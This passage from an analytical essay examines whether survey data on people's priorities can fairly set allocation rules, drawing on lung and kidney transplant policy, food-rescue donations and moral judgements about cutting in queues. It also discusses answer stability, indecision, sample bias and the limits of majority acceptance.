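| Ease of getting the lung to the patient | 10% | 10–20% |

The survey weights here count six groups of respondents equally. Alcorn also gives a version that counts every person equally, which leans towards hospital professionals because they made up 44% of respondents. They were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. The choice between counting people and counting groups therefore affects which priorities get more weight.

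The survey didn't set the weights directly. The lung committee planned to use the results to inform its work (OPTN, 2020), and Alcorn reminds its members that this was "not a public opinion survey". The committee discussed its disagreements at another OPTN meeting (2020) before it repeated the exercise.

In Valapour and colleagues' simulations, deaths on the waiting list over two years fell from 435 under the old rules to between 231 and 280. The new system took effect on 9 March 2023. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that the lung transplant rate had risen by 16 percent one year after the change, and that the median distance between donor hospital and transplant centre had doubled, from 192 to 385 nautical miles (*Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*). This before-and-after comparison can't show how much the survey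 contributed, because the new system also removed rigid geographical boundaries.

The system also harmed patients with blood type O through an error in the scale that turned blood types into points. No survey of priorities could have caught this error, because respondents said only how much biology should matter. The simulations had predicted that the transplant rate for these patients would rise by a fifth to a quarter, but according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, it emerged in July 2023 that the modelling behind the policy had not screened out incompatible blood types. The rate was 218 transplants per 100 patient-years until the network changed the scale that September, and 263 afterwards, which was close to the rate under the old system.

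The network is still adjusting the rules. In October 2025, the lung committee was looking for ways to bring transplant rates and waiting times for patients with type O blood closer to those for patients with other blood types (OPTN, 2025). The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, has campaigned against a later update to the policy and asked for clinical modelling that it says the network omitted. It had gathered nearly 350 public comments at its last count.

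### From one decision to thousands

A vignette describes one customer on one day, but an allocation rule applies the same preference every time. Suppose 51 out of 100 people would send a donation to a shelter and 49 would send it to a food pantry. If the same choice comes up 100 times, a rule that follows the majority sends all 100 donations to the shelter, which perhaps none of the 100 people wanted. Lee and colleagues' models reduce this problem by including past donations, so an organisation that misses out today has a better chance tomorrow. The kidney program does not take past allocations into account, so a 70-year-old who loses one tie will lose the next one to the same kind of patient.

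Small repeated effects can also build up unintentionally. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) discusses algorithms that choose which volunteers to notify about deliveries. Earlier research had shown that these algorithms can produce severe differences between areas in how much food gets rescued. A survey about a single notification would be unlikely to reveal those differences.

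People also change their behaviour once they know the rule. First come, first served rewards time spent waiting, which is hard to fake in a deli, but a patient could build up waiting time on a transplant list by joining early. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the score that US hospitals used for lungs from 2005 left out waiting time, which patients and providers could easily influence. Medical urgency can raise a similar problem. The current score gives priority points to patients who need a machine to add oxygen to their blood, and *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation bridge to transplant* raises the possibility that the new system affects how often hospitals use the machine.

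Lee and colleagues think it is virtually impossible for participants to gain by misreporting their priorities, because each model is used in many unpredictable decisions. This seems too optimistic, because an organisation's size and the poverty of its area change slowly. Someone who works for a small food pantry could favour small organisations in every answer and expect to benefit on average. The gain might be small with 23 models, but it wouldn't require predicting any particular donation.

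Whole regions can also respond to a rule. Okada (2026) models what happens when regions merge their waiting lists in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*. Merging wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. But if the merged list treats all patients equally wherever they live, it can take so many organs from regions with a large supply that they would do better on their own. Okada solves this by adjusting patients' priorities so that no region loses more than a negligible amount by joining. Survey respondents who favour equal treatment may not have considered that some regions could refuse to take part.

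Finally, someone who loses out can reasonably ask why, and a weighted score makes part of the answer easy to give. In two of the simulated weightings for lungs, being under 18 is worth 20 points and ease of delivery at most 10, so a child always ranks above an otherwise identical adult, however far away the child is. OPTN's *Ethical considerations of continuous distribution in organ allocation* counts the visibility of such trade-offs as an advantage of the system.

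A vote among models is harder to explain, because different models may favour the same organisation for different reasons. Lee and colleagues' tool shows each organisation's Borda score, its average rank in each group, and any facts on which it is in the top 10%. Most participants liked seeing this information, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, though she still considered the algorithm fair.

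Explanations of the rule also don't cover cases where staff depart from it. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds early signs of more transplants and fewer deaths on the lung list under the new score, but also a rise in "allocation out of sequence", in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the list. A patient passed over this way can't learn why from the score alone.

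## Whether people give the same answer twice

The kidney-exchange weights and the queue survey results both come from answers that people gave only once. A designer who relies on such answers assumes that the same people would give the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks.

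### Ten sessions in two weeks

Each question described two patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. In the first study, participants saw each patient's number of dependants, expected years of life gained, daily drinks and past crimes. The second study gave five facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list and obesity. Both studies were small, with 15 participants in the first and 40 in the second, according to Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), who reused the data in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*.

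When a repeated question was uncontroversial, with one patient better off on every count, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial questions, where some facts favoured one patient and some the other, they changed their answers 10 to 18% of the time according to the abstract, but about 10 to 14% according to the results for individual questions.

A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range. It described patients by eight facts and repeated six comparisons twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, the facts split four against four. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20% of the time. They were less consistent when they found a comparison difficult, considered more facts, or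 took longer to answer.

The follow-up reports only on the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who return for a third session may be more careful than those who don't, so the figures may be too low. The researchers also reshuffled the facts and swapped the patients' positions on the screen each time, so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. Some of the changed answers could therefore be reactions to the layout. Freedman and colleagues had reversed the patients' positions for half the respondents in their kidney survey to guard against this, but that only balances the effect across the group.

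### Changed minds and random slips

People may change an answer between sessions because they have thought more about the question, or just because they are tired. If all the changes were random slips, answers given a week apart would agree as well as answers given a day apart. To check this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

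The researchers also divided participants by how consistent their repeated answers were and how well their models agreed from one session to the next. For the 153 people below the median on both measures, a model trained on one session tended to make more errors the later the test questions came. This trend was clear for three of the four training sessions. So some people's standards probably drifted within two weeks, though most of the variation could be noise.

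Many of the more consistent participants relied increasingly on the one or two facts they considered most important. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been bored and looking for a shortcut. A designer would want to keep the first change and ignore the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Inconsistent answers limit how well any model can predict them. Suppose a person has a usual answer to a question and gives it with probability s on each occasion, regardless of what they said before. A model that knows the usual answer will match their next answer with probability s. A model that reproduces one session perfectly will do worse, because it copies that session's slips. It matches the next session only if the person gives their usual answer both times or departs from it both times, which has the probability

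s² + (1 − s)²

If s is 0.86, the first model is right 86% of the time and the copying model about 76%. The 76% assumes that everyone is equally consistent. If some people always give the same answer and others answer at random, but the average is still 86%, the copying model can also score up to 86%.

The real ceiling may be lower than the published figures imply, because a person's most common answer in a short series depends partly on chance. Someone who chose between two answers at random six times would give their more common answer about 66% of the time on average, so they would seem to depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time instead of 50%.

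The ceiling also depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions in a survey are uncontroversial and people are 99% consistent on them, the ceiling for the whole survey rises from 86% to about 92%. A researcher can therefore make a model look better by adding easy questions.

It is tempting to apply this to SEP-Table, which predicted queue judgements with an accuracy of 0.787. If respondents depart from their usual answers 20% of the time, SEP-Table is already close to the limit. If they do so 5% of the time, a better model could gain 16 points. Nobody has repeated the queue survey with the same people, and there are several reasons not to borrow the kidney figure:

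- The kidney studies chose some comparisons because they were hard. Few people would need to think for long about a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar.
- A queue has a default rule. Someone who believes that nobody should ever cut in line can give the same answer to every vignette, every time, but no equally simple rule tells people which of two patients to save.
- Disagreement between people doesn't show that individuals are inconsistent. The 56% who accepted cutting in line for a refill of tap water, and the 44% who didn't, might all say the same again.
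- SEP-Table uses ratings that respondents gave in the same sitting as their judgements. If a bad mood lowers both, the model can predict an answer that the person wouldn't normally give, which a model trained on last week's answers can't do.

### What a forced answer hides

Some inconsistent answers may come from people who had no firm view but had to answer "yes" or "no" in the queue survey. A "yes" could mean that the cashier ought to serve the customer first, or that either order is fine.

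In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients, but let only one group answer "flip a coin". That group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. On one question, 22 people in that group chose the more popular patient, 5 chose the other and 35 chose the coin. The group without the coin option split 54 to 6 on the same question.

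A common way to handle such answers is to count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient. On that question, this would give the more popular patient 64% of the vote, compared with 90% when people had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, nearly everyone who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the same patient if forced to choose. Over all 15 questions, about 71% of those who wanted to flip a coin must have gone with the majority. They seem to have had a slight preference that they didn't think should decide who got a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only in whether they have three or four drinks a week. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to, but most preferred the coin when it was an option.

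The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test treated all the answers as independent even though each person gave 15. The true p-value is probably higher.

Choosing a coin flip can mean "they are equally deserving" or "I can't compare them". In a preference graph, the first is indifference and the second is incomparability. A survey could separate the two by making one patient's case slightly stronger and asking again. Someone who thought the patients were equal should now choose the stronger case, while someone who couldn't compare them may still be unable to choose.

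### Five models of indecision

McElfresh and colleagues turned several possible reasons for indecision into formal models. Each patient i has a value u(i), which is a weighted sum of age, drinking and number of dependants. The model gives a score S to each of the three possible answers, and the probability of answer r is

P(r) = e^(S_r) / (e^(S_A) + e^(S_B) + e^(S_coin))

In the simplest model, the score for choosing patient A is u(A) − u(B), the score for choosing B is u(B) − u(A), and the coin has a fixed score λ. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0.5 and λ is 0.2. The model predicts A 47% of the time, B 17% and the coin 35%. If A's value rises to 2, the coin's probability falls to 21%. The other models use different scores for the same three answers.

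The researchers fitted the models separately to each participant in a second survey, using 20 answers for fitting and 20 for testing. The table shows how many people each model fitted best. It leaves out 26 people who could have chosen the coin but never did.

| Model | People flip a coin when | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients are about equally deserving | 29 | 26 |
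| Large difference | One patient is far more deserving | 11 | 31 |
| Both weak | Neither patient seems deserving enough | 8 | 1 |
| Both strong | Both patients seem very deserving | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every count | 0 | 2 |
| Standard choice model | (no theory of indecision) | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | (no theory of indecision) | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | (no theory of indecision) | 30 | 61 |

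No single explanation for why people hesitate fits everyone. The usual assumption, that people hesitate only between nearly equal options, fits best for about a quarter of those who could flip a coin. The neural network fits more people than any other model, but it doesn't explain why they hesitated, and for the typical person who could flip a coin, it predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing. With only 20 test answers per person, many of these model rankings could easily change.

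The forced choices provide very little information about why people hesitate. The "small difference" and "large difference" models are based on opposite claims, yet they predict the typical person's answers equally well in the forced-choice group. A designer who has only yes-or-no data can't recover the reasons by fitting a more sophisticated model.

Allowing indecision also makes answers harder to predict. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree on the data from this second survey. It predicted 78% of forced choices but only 64% of answers when the coin was available, partly because there were three possible answers instead of two. They also fine-tuned small language models on the answers. The models learned to choose the coin, but usually in the wrong cases, and they missed over three quarters of the cases in which a person had chosen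 it.

Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with more specific options, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". They tested these only on language models, which rarely chose them. Testing people in the same way would be more useful for a queue survey, because a customer's reason for cutting often leaves out something that matters, such as how long the request will take.

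### How people say they decide

Interviews can show what people were thinking when they hesitated. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Each participant discussed which facts should count, then talked through three comparisons. Many people in the stability study had changed their answers to two of these comparisons.

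Ten of the 20 people applied thresholds to the facts or transformed them in some other way. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. The same person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small beside a five-year difference in life expectancy. Some people ranked the facts and went down the list until they found a large enough difference, while others gave each patient points. For some, one fact determined whether another mattered, as when a patient's children counted only if they were young.

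Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. One participant had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but began to use working hours as a sign of quality of life when they appeared in a comparison, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". So listing a fact in a survey may lead people to use it. The queue vignettes could have the same effect, since mentioning a 24-hour medical fast encourages respondents to consider hunger.

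Researchers usually fit a model with fixed weights, in which every extra dependant or year of life adds the same amount to a patient's score. Suppose a person would give up five years of added life to favour a patient with one dependant over a patient with none, but nothing for a second dependant. A fixed-weight model might settle on 2.5 years per dependant, which would lead to two kinds of mistake:

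| Patient A | Patient B | Person chooses | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dependant | No dependants, 4 more years of life | A | B |
| Two dependants | One dependant, 1 more year of life | B | A |

Cousins and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with a separate curve for each fact about a patient. A curve can rise sharply from zero dependants to one and then stay flat, and its shape can depend on one other fact. The model adds up the heights of the curves for each patient and compares the totals.

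The new model was right 90% of the time in both parts of the stability study, while logistic regression, a standard fixed-weight method, scored 90% and 89%. The new model's curves could still better describe how people decide. For one participant, they showed that dependants had a nearly threshold-like effect and that extra years of life mattered only for patients with no dependants. But if people's own inconsistency limits accuracy to a little over 90%, a model that describes their decisions better can hardly score higher. Randomly generated comparisons may also include few cases like those in the table, where the two kinds of model disagree.

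A survey could look for such cases by choosing each question based on a person's earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that how well this works depends on what the program assumes about people's preferences and how much their answers vary. If the program treats a slip as a firm view, it may then ask the wrong questions.

The interviews also have limits, because people may give reasons that had no part in their decision, and three comparisons are too few to check whether they follow the rules they describe. Most participants said that assigning weights was close to what they did, but they could give only a rough order of importance, not numbers.

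None of these studies measured the effect of real stakes. Most participants were lay people deciding about invented patients. A transplant committee might be more consistent because it has written criteria, or less consistent because its cases are harder. In field studies of queues, people often don't object to the kinds of cutting that survey respondents reject, but no study has compared the same person's survey answers with what they do in a line.

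### Getting steadier answers

Asking the same question several times reduces the effect of slips. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a single answer matches it 86% of the time, the majority of three answers about 95%, and the majority of five about 98%. This assumes that slips are independent and that the person's view doesn't change between answers. Repetition doesn't raise the maximum accuracy with which a model can predict the next answer, since that answer will still differ from the usual one 14% of the time, but it brings the model closer to that maximum. Repeating questions across sessions is difficult, however. In the follow-up study, only 132 of the 1,227 attentive participants completed all five sessions. Repeating a few questions within one session is easier, although people may remember what they said.

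The best evidence for letting people abstain is the coin-flip experiment, where the option changed both how many people took a side and how their answers were split. The experiment doesn't show how to count abstentions. The researchers who ran it think that depends on why people abstain, so a queue survey would need at least two extra answers, "either is fine" and "I can't say".

The case for giving people time to reflect is weaker. Some of those interviewed revised their views when they had to give reasons, and Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys or using citizens' assemblies, but they didn't check whether the revised views lasted. In the follow-up study, slower answers were slightly less stable even after the researchers allowed for difficulty, but people may have been slow because they were already unsure. The queue survey's comparison of question orders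 is inconclusive because it could have missed a modest effect. To test whether reflection helps, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to answer quickly or reflect first, then question both groups again a week later.

Reporting uncertainty has better support, because models can partly predict which answers will change. The follow-up used each person's answers to other questions to score the two patients in a comparison, and treated the comparison as harder for that person when the scores were closer. People were less consistent when the scores were close. A program could therefore attach a warning to a prediction based on close scores, even if nobody had answered that question twice. The warning would be less useful for people whose views are changing, because the scores come from their old answers.

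If researchers repeated the queue survey, they could use the preference graph to look for the source of a changed answer. Suppose a respondent accepts cutting in line for tap water in the first week and rejects it in the second. If their rating of the effect on the last person in line has also fallen, they may have changed their estimate of the harm. If all their ratings are the same, they may have changed their standard or made a mistake, and a third session could help distinguish the two. The kidney follow-up recorded how long people took, but it can't show what changed between one answer and the next, because it asked people to rank the facts and describe their strategy only once, after they had finished all five sessions.

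## Whose queueing norms the data contain

Even if people's answers stayed the same from week to week, a graph built from them would describe only the people who took the survey. Little is known about who took the 2020 queue survey because Awad and colleagues collected no demographic data. They instead quote averages for Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 55% are women and 80% were born after 1970, with a median household income of $47,000. If the respondents were typical of these workers, only about a fifth were 50 or older.

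The attention check removed about a quarter of the participants, which may also have changed the makeup of the sample. If people who read English slowly failed the check more often, the final sample would underrepresent them, but there is no way to tell from the data whether they did.

Later queue studies recorded more about their participants. Kwon and colleagues recruited people for the water game through the website Prolific, and White and colleagues used Mechanical Turk for the classroom stories.

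| Study | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 25 vignettes | 301 | Not recorded |
| Water game, moral judgements | 49 recruited | Mean age 34, 69% white, all but one raised in the US |
| Water game, ratings of everyone leaving the line | 50 recruited | Mean age 38, 79% white, all but one raised in the US |
| Classroom stories, first study | 48 | US adults, mean age 36 |
| Classroom stories, second study | 200 | US adults, mean age 38 |

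The best-known field studies don't widen the range much, since they took place in New York and Melbourne.

Awad and colleagues expect their patterns to hold for other queues, and ideally for other rules. Their sample gives little support for this outside the United States. The percentages are the results least likely to hold in other countries. In the sample, 56% accept cutting in line for tap water, but the figure might be 30% or 80% elsewhere, and people might rank the excuses in a different order. The graph's direct arrow from location to judgement is also doubtful abroad, because it could reflect what Americans think of airport security.

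Other results depend less on who took part. A single group is enough to disprove the idea that everybody follows a flat ban on cutting. The water game compared the same people's judgements on different maps, so it is still evidence that some people consider what would happen if everyone left the line. The comparison between SEP-Table and XGBoost is also unaffected, because both programs predicted the same people's answers.

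The sample matters beyond the original survey because other researchers reuse the answers. Jin and colleagues scored language models against majority judgements of these line-cutting stories. A model that had learned the customs of a country where older customers always go first could score lower as a result.

### Comparisons between countries and groups

No published study appears to have given the same queue vignettes to people in several countries. Much of the writing about national queueing habits is descriptive. For example, Darden School of Business' *waiting in line around the world* advises retailers that customers in some countries expect to jostle for attention, while in others a disorderly crowd could permanently damage a brand. That is plausible, but a designer can't learn from it how many people in either kind of country would let a diabetic customer go first.

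The closest thing to a cross-country experiment on queue-jumping is *Bribing to Queue-Jump* (Drichoutis, Grimm and Karakostas, 2020), in which 604 participants in Athens and Nuremberg played a bribery game. Three players wait in line for a public official, and in each of 24 rounds the player at the front earns 100 units and then goes to the back. The player in third place can pay the official 20 units to be first in the next round. The player in second place can also pay, but only to avoid being overtaken.

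In the first round, Greek groups were 27% more likely to bribe than German groups. By the tenth round the difference had disappeared, because the Germans had started to bribe as often as the Greeks. The early difference came from bribes to jump the queue, although the Greek members of the research team had expected it to come from defensive bribes. In mixed groups, the player in the minority bribed less, whether Greek or German.

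A survey that asks each question once, like the first round of this game, might find a real difference between two countries that would disappear once people had experience of the same system. But people can bribe without approving of bribery, and the players who began to bribe more may have done so because they were tired of losing.

The available figures on saving places come from the United States. In a YouGov poll of 10,000 Americans, 30% said it was never acceptable to join a friend in line, and another 54% thought one person could save at least one place, according to *How Many Spots in Line Can One Person Save for Their Friends*, a report by the radio station 93.9 Xindy. Respondents in the queue survey were less tolerant of someone joining a friend at the front of the bathroom line, but that vignette didn't say the friend had been saving a place. This may matter, because the 238 U2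 fans surveyed in Philadelphia said they would react more negatively to a stranger pushing in than to a friend taking a saved place, according to the British Psychological Society.

The poll also gives a rough idea of how much a sample's age matters. Only 17% of people under 25 said that joining a friend was never acceptable, compared with 38% of people over 55. The figure would be 27.5% in a sample split equally between these two groups, and about 21% in one with four younger people for every older one. A six-point shift wouldn't change the majority view on the spoon or the soda, but it could on the water refill (56% acceptance) or the airport café worker (45%).

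### Arrival order against need

Medical surveys have asked more directly whether arrival order or need should come first. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, Yousef, Alhalaseh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 754 people in Jordan, including doctors, medical students and religious scholars. Respondents ranked principles for allocating three scarce goods. The table shows how many lay respondents ranked each principle first.

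| Scarce good | Lay people | Sickest first | Order of registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated kidneys | 274 | 55% | 10% |
| Hospital beds in a flu epidemic | 216 | 58% | 7% |
| An expensive cancer drug | 200 | 55% | 8% |

Two of the three scenarios came from a Swiss study, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues' *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (2016), in which about 84% of lay people supported treating the sickest first and about 69% supported first come, first served. The Swiss percentages add up to more than 100, so many people must have supported both principles, whereas the Jordanian figures count only each person's first choice, even if that person thought both were fair. The higher Swiss figure for first come, first served therefore doesn't show that the Swiss care far more about arrival order than Jordanians do.

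The Jordanian sample isn't representative either. The researchers reached lay people through social media and asked them to pass the link on, and nearly three quarters of these respondents had an undergraduate education. The list of principles also began with "sickest first", which may have increased support for it.

Differences between groups in one country can be as large as those people attribute to culture. In Jordan, 33% of doctors put the sickest first for kidneys, compared with 55% of lay people. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes an Australian study in which the general public gave high priority to need and to long waits, while health professionals favoured the patients most likely to benefit. So a hospital would probably get a different preference graph from its staff's answers than from its patients' answers.

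*Lottery or Triage* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison, although it concerns lotteries, which ignore both need and arrival order. The researchers asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. On a scale from 0 to 100, half rated a lottery and the other half rated a committee of expert doctors. The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61, and the committee scored higher in every country.

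Support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. But Chile also gave the committee its lowest rating (51) and India gave it the highest (70), so some of the difference may come from how people in the two countries use a 100-point scale. Comparing the two methods within each country helps to correct for this. Chileans preferred the committee by 30 points and Indians by 7, which still seems a substantial difference. If researchers repeated the queue survey abroad, they would also need to allow for differences in how people use its scale of −50 to +50.

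Thomas and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Awad and others, with representative samples totalling 4,000 people in four countries, plus 7,599 volunteers in 20 countries. Opinion was polarised. Large groups wanted extensive triage, meaning that doctors choose patients by medical criteria, while other large groups wanted none, preferring a lottery or first come, first served. Averaging the two views would give a policy that few people in either group wanted.

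### Age, disability and status

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, made cultural differences a prominent topic in machine ethics. Visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Awad and his colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People tended to spare the young over the old and high-status people over low-status people, but both preferences were weaker in an "Eastern" group of countries than in a "Southern" group that included much of Latin America.

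The participants were volunteers who had found the site themselves, and most were young, male and college-educated. The kind of person who finds such a site may differ between countries, which would make the countries look more or less alike than they are. Choosing whom a car should kill is also very different from choosing who waits another minute.

Researchers still use these scores as norms. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses them to test robots that allocate scarce help under a language model's control, with the United States, China, Japan and Mexico as examples. Of 117 countries, the one with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that people there were indifferent. The main test is whether the robot's preferences put the countries in the same order as the scores do. This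 avoids assuming that people feel as strongly about a queue as about a car crash. However, a robot could favour one group too much in every country, whether slightly or enormously, and still pass.

Attitudes to age also depend on how researchers ask. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers named age more often than any other fact and mostly chose the younger patient. Yet *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, an analysis of survey data from 28 nations, finds that majorities in most countries reject age, lifestyle and social responsibility as grounds for priority in health care. The American workers may have been unusual. They may also have disliked using age as a policy but relied on it when they had to choose between two otherwise similar patients.

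There seem to be no comparable figures on priority in queues for older people, disabled people or people of high rank. Even the medical research is narrower than it looks. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, published in 2025, covers only North America and Europe, and cites Awad's work as a reason to expect different answers elsewhere.

### Four ways narrow norms get in

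Researchers' own norms enter a preference graph before anyone answers a question, because researchers choose the vignettes. The 25 stories in the queue survey include a crying baby and an aide to an elderly person who is already at the front of the line, but nobody who is pregnant, uses a wheelchair or can't stand for long. In a place where parents with babies have a right to go first, the story about the baby wouldn't describe an exception.

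*NormAct* (2026), which tests whether robots follow unspoken social norms, shows that this choice still matters. Its tasks include waiting in a queue and giving priority to an elder, and its designers specify one applicable norm for each scenario. If an elderly person stands at the back of a line, both norms seem to apply, and somebody has to decide which the robot should follow.

The evaluation questions further limit what the graph can represent. None of the seven in the queue survey asked whether the cutter deserved respect because of age, or had a right to go first because of a disability. A respondent might think that letting an older customer cut in would make everyone else worse off but is still the decent thing to do. That person would give low ratings and answer "yes". Because the graph cannot represent the reason, the answer would look like noise.

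The Jordanian survey used a list of principles from the Swiss study, and the researchers learned only from the survey's comment box that the list left something out. Of the 100 people who wrote comments, 27 said that a patient's social value should count too, for example if the patient was a family's main provider. Those 27 are under 4% of the sample, and other respondents might have disagreed with them.

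The next step is choosing respondents. A survey in English on an American website reaches few people who grew up with other queueing customs, and it may also miss people in the United States who are older, poorer or too ill to do small tasks online. The last step is the majority vote, which can remove views the survey has recorded.

### When 55% refuse

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether someone with a bowel disease may go to the front of a bathroom line. The person can't safely wait ten minutes but isn't about to have an accident. Suppose 55 people say no and 45 say yes, including all four respondents who have the disease themselves.

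A plain majority table stores "no" for this case, so a machine that uses it refuses every later person with the disease. The stored answer would be the same if 95 people had refused, so the table does not record that 45 accepted. It would also be the same if the four people with the disease had all said "no". Those four could have changed it only if at least five or six of the people who refused had accepted too, depending on how the machine settles a tie.

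SEP-Table keeps a little more information, because it stores a separate majority answer for each of four groups of ratings. For one of its questions, the answers might look like this:

| Rating group | Accept | Refuse | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4 | 21 | No |
| Second | 9 | 16 | No |
| Third | 12 | 13 | No |
| Highest | 20 | 5 | Yes |

If the other questions split in the same way, SEP-Table can predict that a respondent with very high ratings will say "yes". But a machine at a bathroom door would have to use the survey's average ratings. These will normally fall in one of the two middle groups, so it will still answer "no" every time.

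If there were no machine, the person with the disease asked whoever was at the front of the line, and people at the front were like the survey respondents, about 45 requests in 100 would succeed. With the machine, none would, and the same few people would bear the whole loss. A perfectly representative sample wouldn't prevent this, because the problem arises after the researchers have collected the answers.

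### Remedies and their costs

The most familiar remedy is quota sampling, in which researchers set targets so that the sample matches the population on chosen characteristics. Thomas and colleagues set quotas for age, education, gender and region in most of their 14 countries. They still had too many well-educated people in most countries, and their samples in India and Uganda were mainly urban. They then gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, which helps if the few poorly educated people who joined an online panel think like those who didn't.

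Quotas also do little for small groups. If one person in 200 has a particular disease, a sample of 301 will contain one or two people who have it. Even the study of 15,380 people would have had only five or six per country. Researchers could recruit people with the disease separately, but only if they had thought to include that disease.

Another remedy is to build a separate graph for each place. This would let a machine in Amman follow different customs from one in Chicago, but it would need far more data. Repeating the 301-person queue survey in 14 countries would take about 4,200 people, and each answer stored in SEP-Table would still come from only about 20 people.

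Separate graphs also encourage stereotyping, because people within a country disagree with each other. In the 28-nation analysis, country characteristics explained only a small share of the variation in attitudes, and age, education, social position and self-interest also played a part. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) similarly found that judgements of offensive language differed between regions, but that cultural background only partly explained the differences. Individuals' concern for care and purity also mattered.

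Choosing a preference graph by the machine's location is easier to defend than choosing one by the customer's presumed nationality. At an international airport, using nationality would mean guessing where each traveller comes from and then treating them as an average person from that country. Using location has a milder version of the same fault, since it treats everyone in Chicago as an average Chicagoan.

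A designer could instead give extra weight to the people a decision affects most. Some evidence suggests that they answer differently. In *Race and resource allocation*, fewer than 15% of US and UK respondents gave a patient from a racial minority priority for a ventilator, but the share was higher among UK respondents from ethnic minorities. But people don't always favour those in greatest need. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* mentions German interviews in which patients and their representatives prioritised patients with a longer life expectancy.

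In the bathroom example, if each of the four people with the disease counts three times, the vote is 53 to 55 and the machine still refuses. If each counts four times, the vote is 57 to 55 and the machine lets the person in. Nothing in the survey shows whether three or four is correct. The food charity's participants chose voting weights for themselves, but they knew which groups had a stake in the donations. In a bathroom line, the people waiting are also affected, and some may have conditions of their own. The researchers would also have to ask respondents about their health, which some would reasonably refuse to discuss.

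The machine could also show the disagreement to an attendant. Instead of "no", the screen could show that 45 of 100 respondents would let the person in, including all four who have the disease. The attendant could then ask a question or look at the line. This preserves the most information, but the attendant's own norms now affect the result, and two attendants may treat the same person differently. A breakdown by nationality or age could make matters worse by leading attendants to guess what customers think from how they look. An automatic gate has no attendant to read the screen, so its designers would still have to choose a default answer for cases where people disagree.

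## Whether a machine should follow what respondents accept

A designer with a perfect sample and perfectly steady answers would still have to decide what to do with them. Awad and colleagues call their work descriptive. But Awad and colleagues also want to build agents that act "in ways that are morally acceptable to humans", and they plan to use the queue data to generate plans of action for machines. That step needs an argument, which they don't spell out. It might go like this:

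1. A machine that shares a queue with people should act in ways those people find acceptable.
2. Surveys reveal what they find acceptable.
3. A model fitted to the survey answers carries this over to new cases.
4. So the machine should follow the model.

### Popular and wrong

Premise 1 treats acceptance as enough to justify an act. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, disputes this by contrasting moral judgements with a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, whose average Francis Galton found in 1907 to be almost exactly right. Moral questions have no answer that can be checked the way an ox's weight can, so the paper calls it a category error to average moral judgements as if they were guesses. It adds that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views, which a model trained on their answers could reproduce. Such a model might send Roma customers to the back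 of the line, and it would do so more reliably if the sample were more representative.

These two points are in tension, because a majority can be wrong about the Roma only if moral questions can have wrong answers. The points are compatible if an answer can be wrong even though nobody can check it by measurement.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, make a similar point about the Moral Machine. Its designers never asked whether a car should spare members of the respondent's own ethnic group. Many people would probably have said yes, and a designer should ignore that preference however strong it is.

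The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless" and the idea of sampling preferences to decide who dies "outrageous in the extreme". Its researchers had offered the three strongest preferences (for sparing humans, more lives and the young) only as building blocks for discussion, even if policymakers later rejected them.

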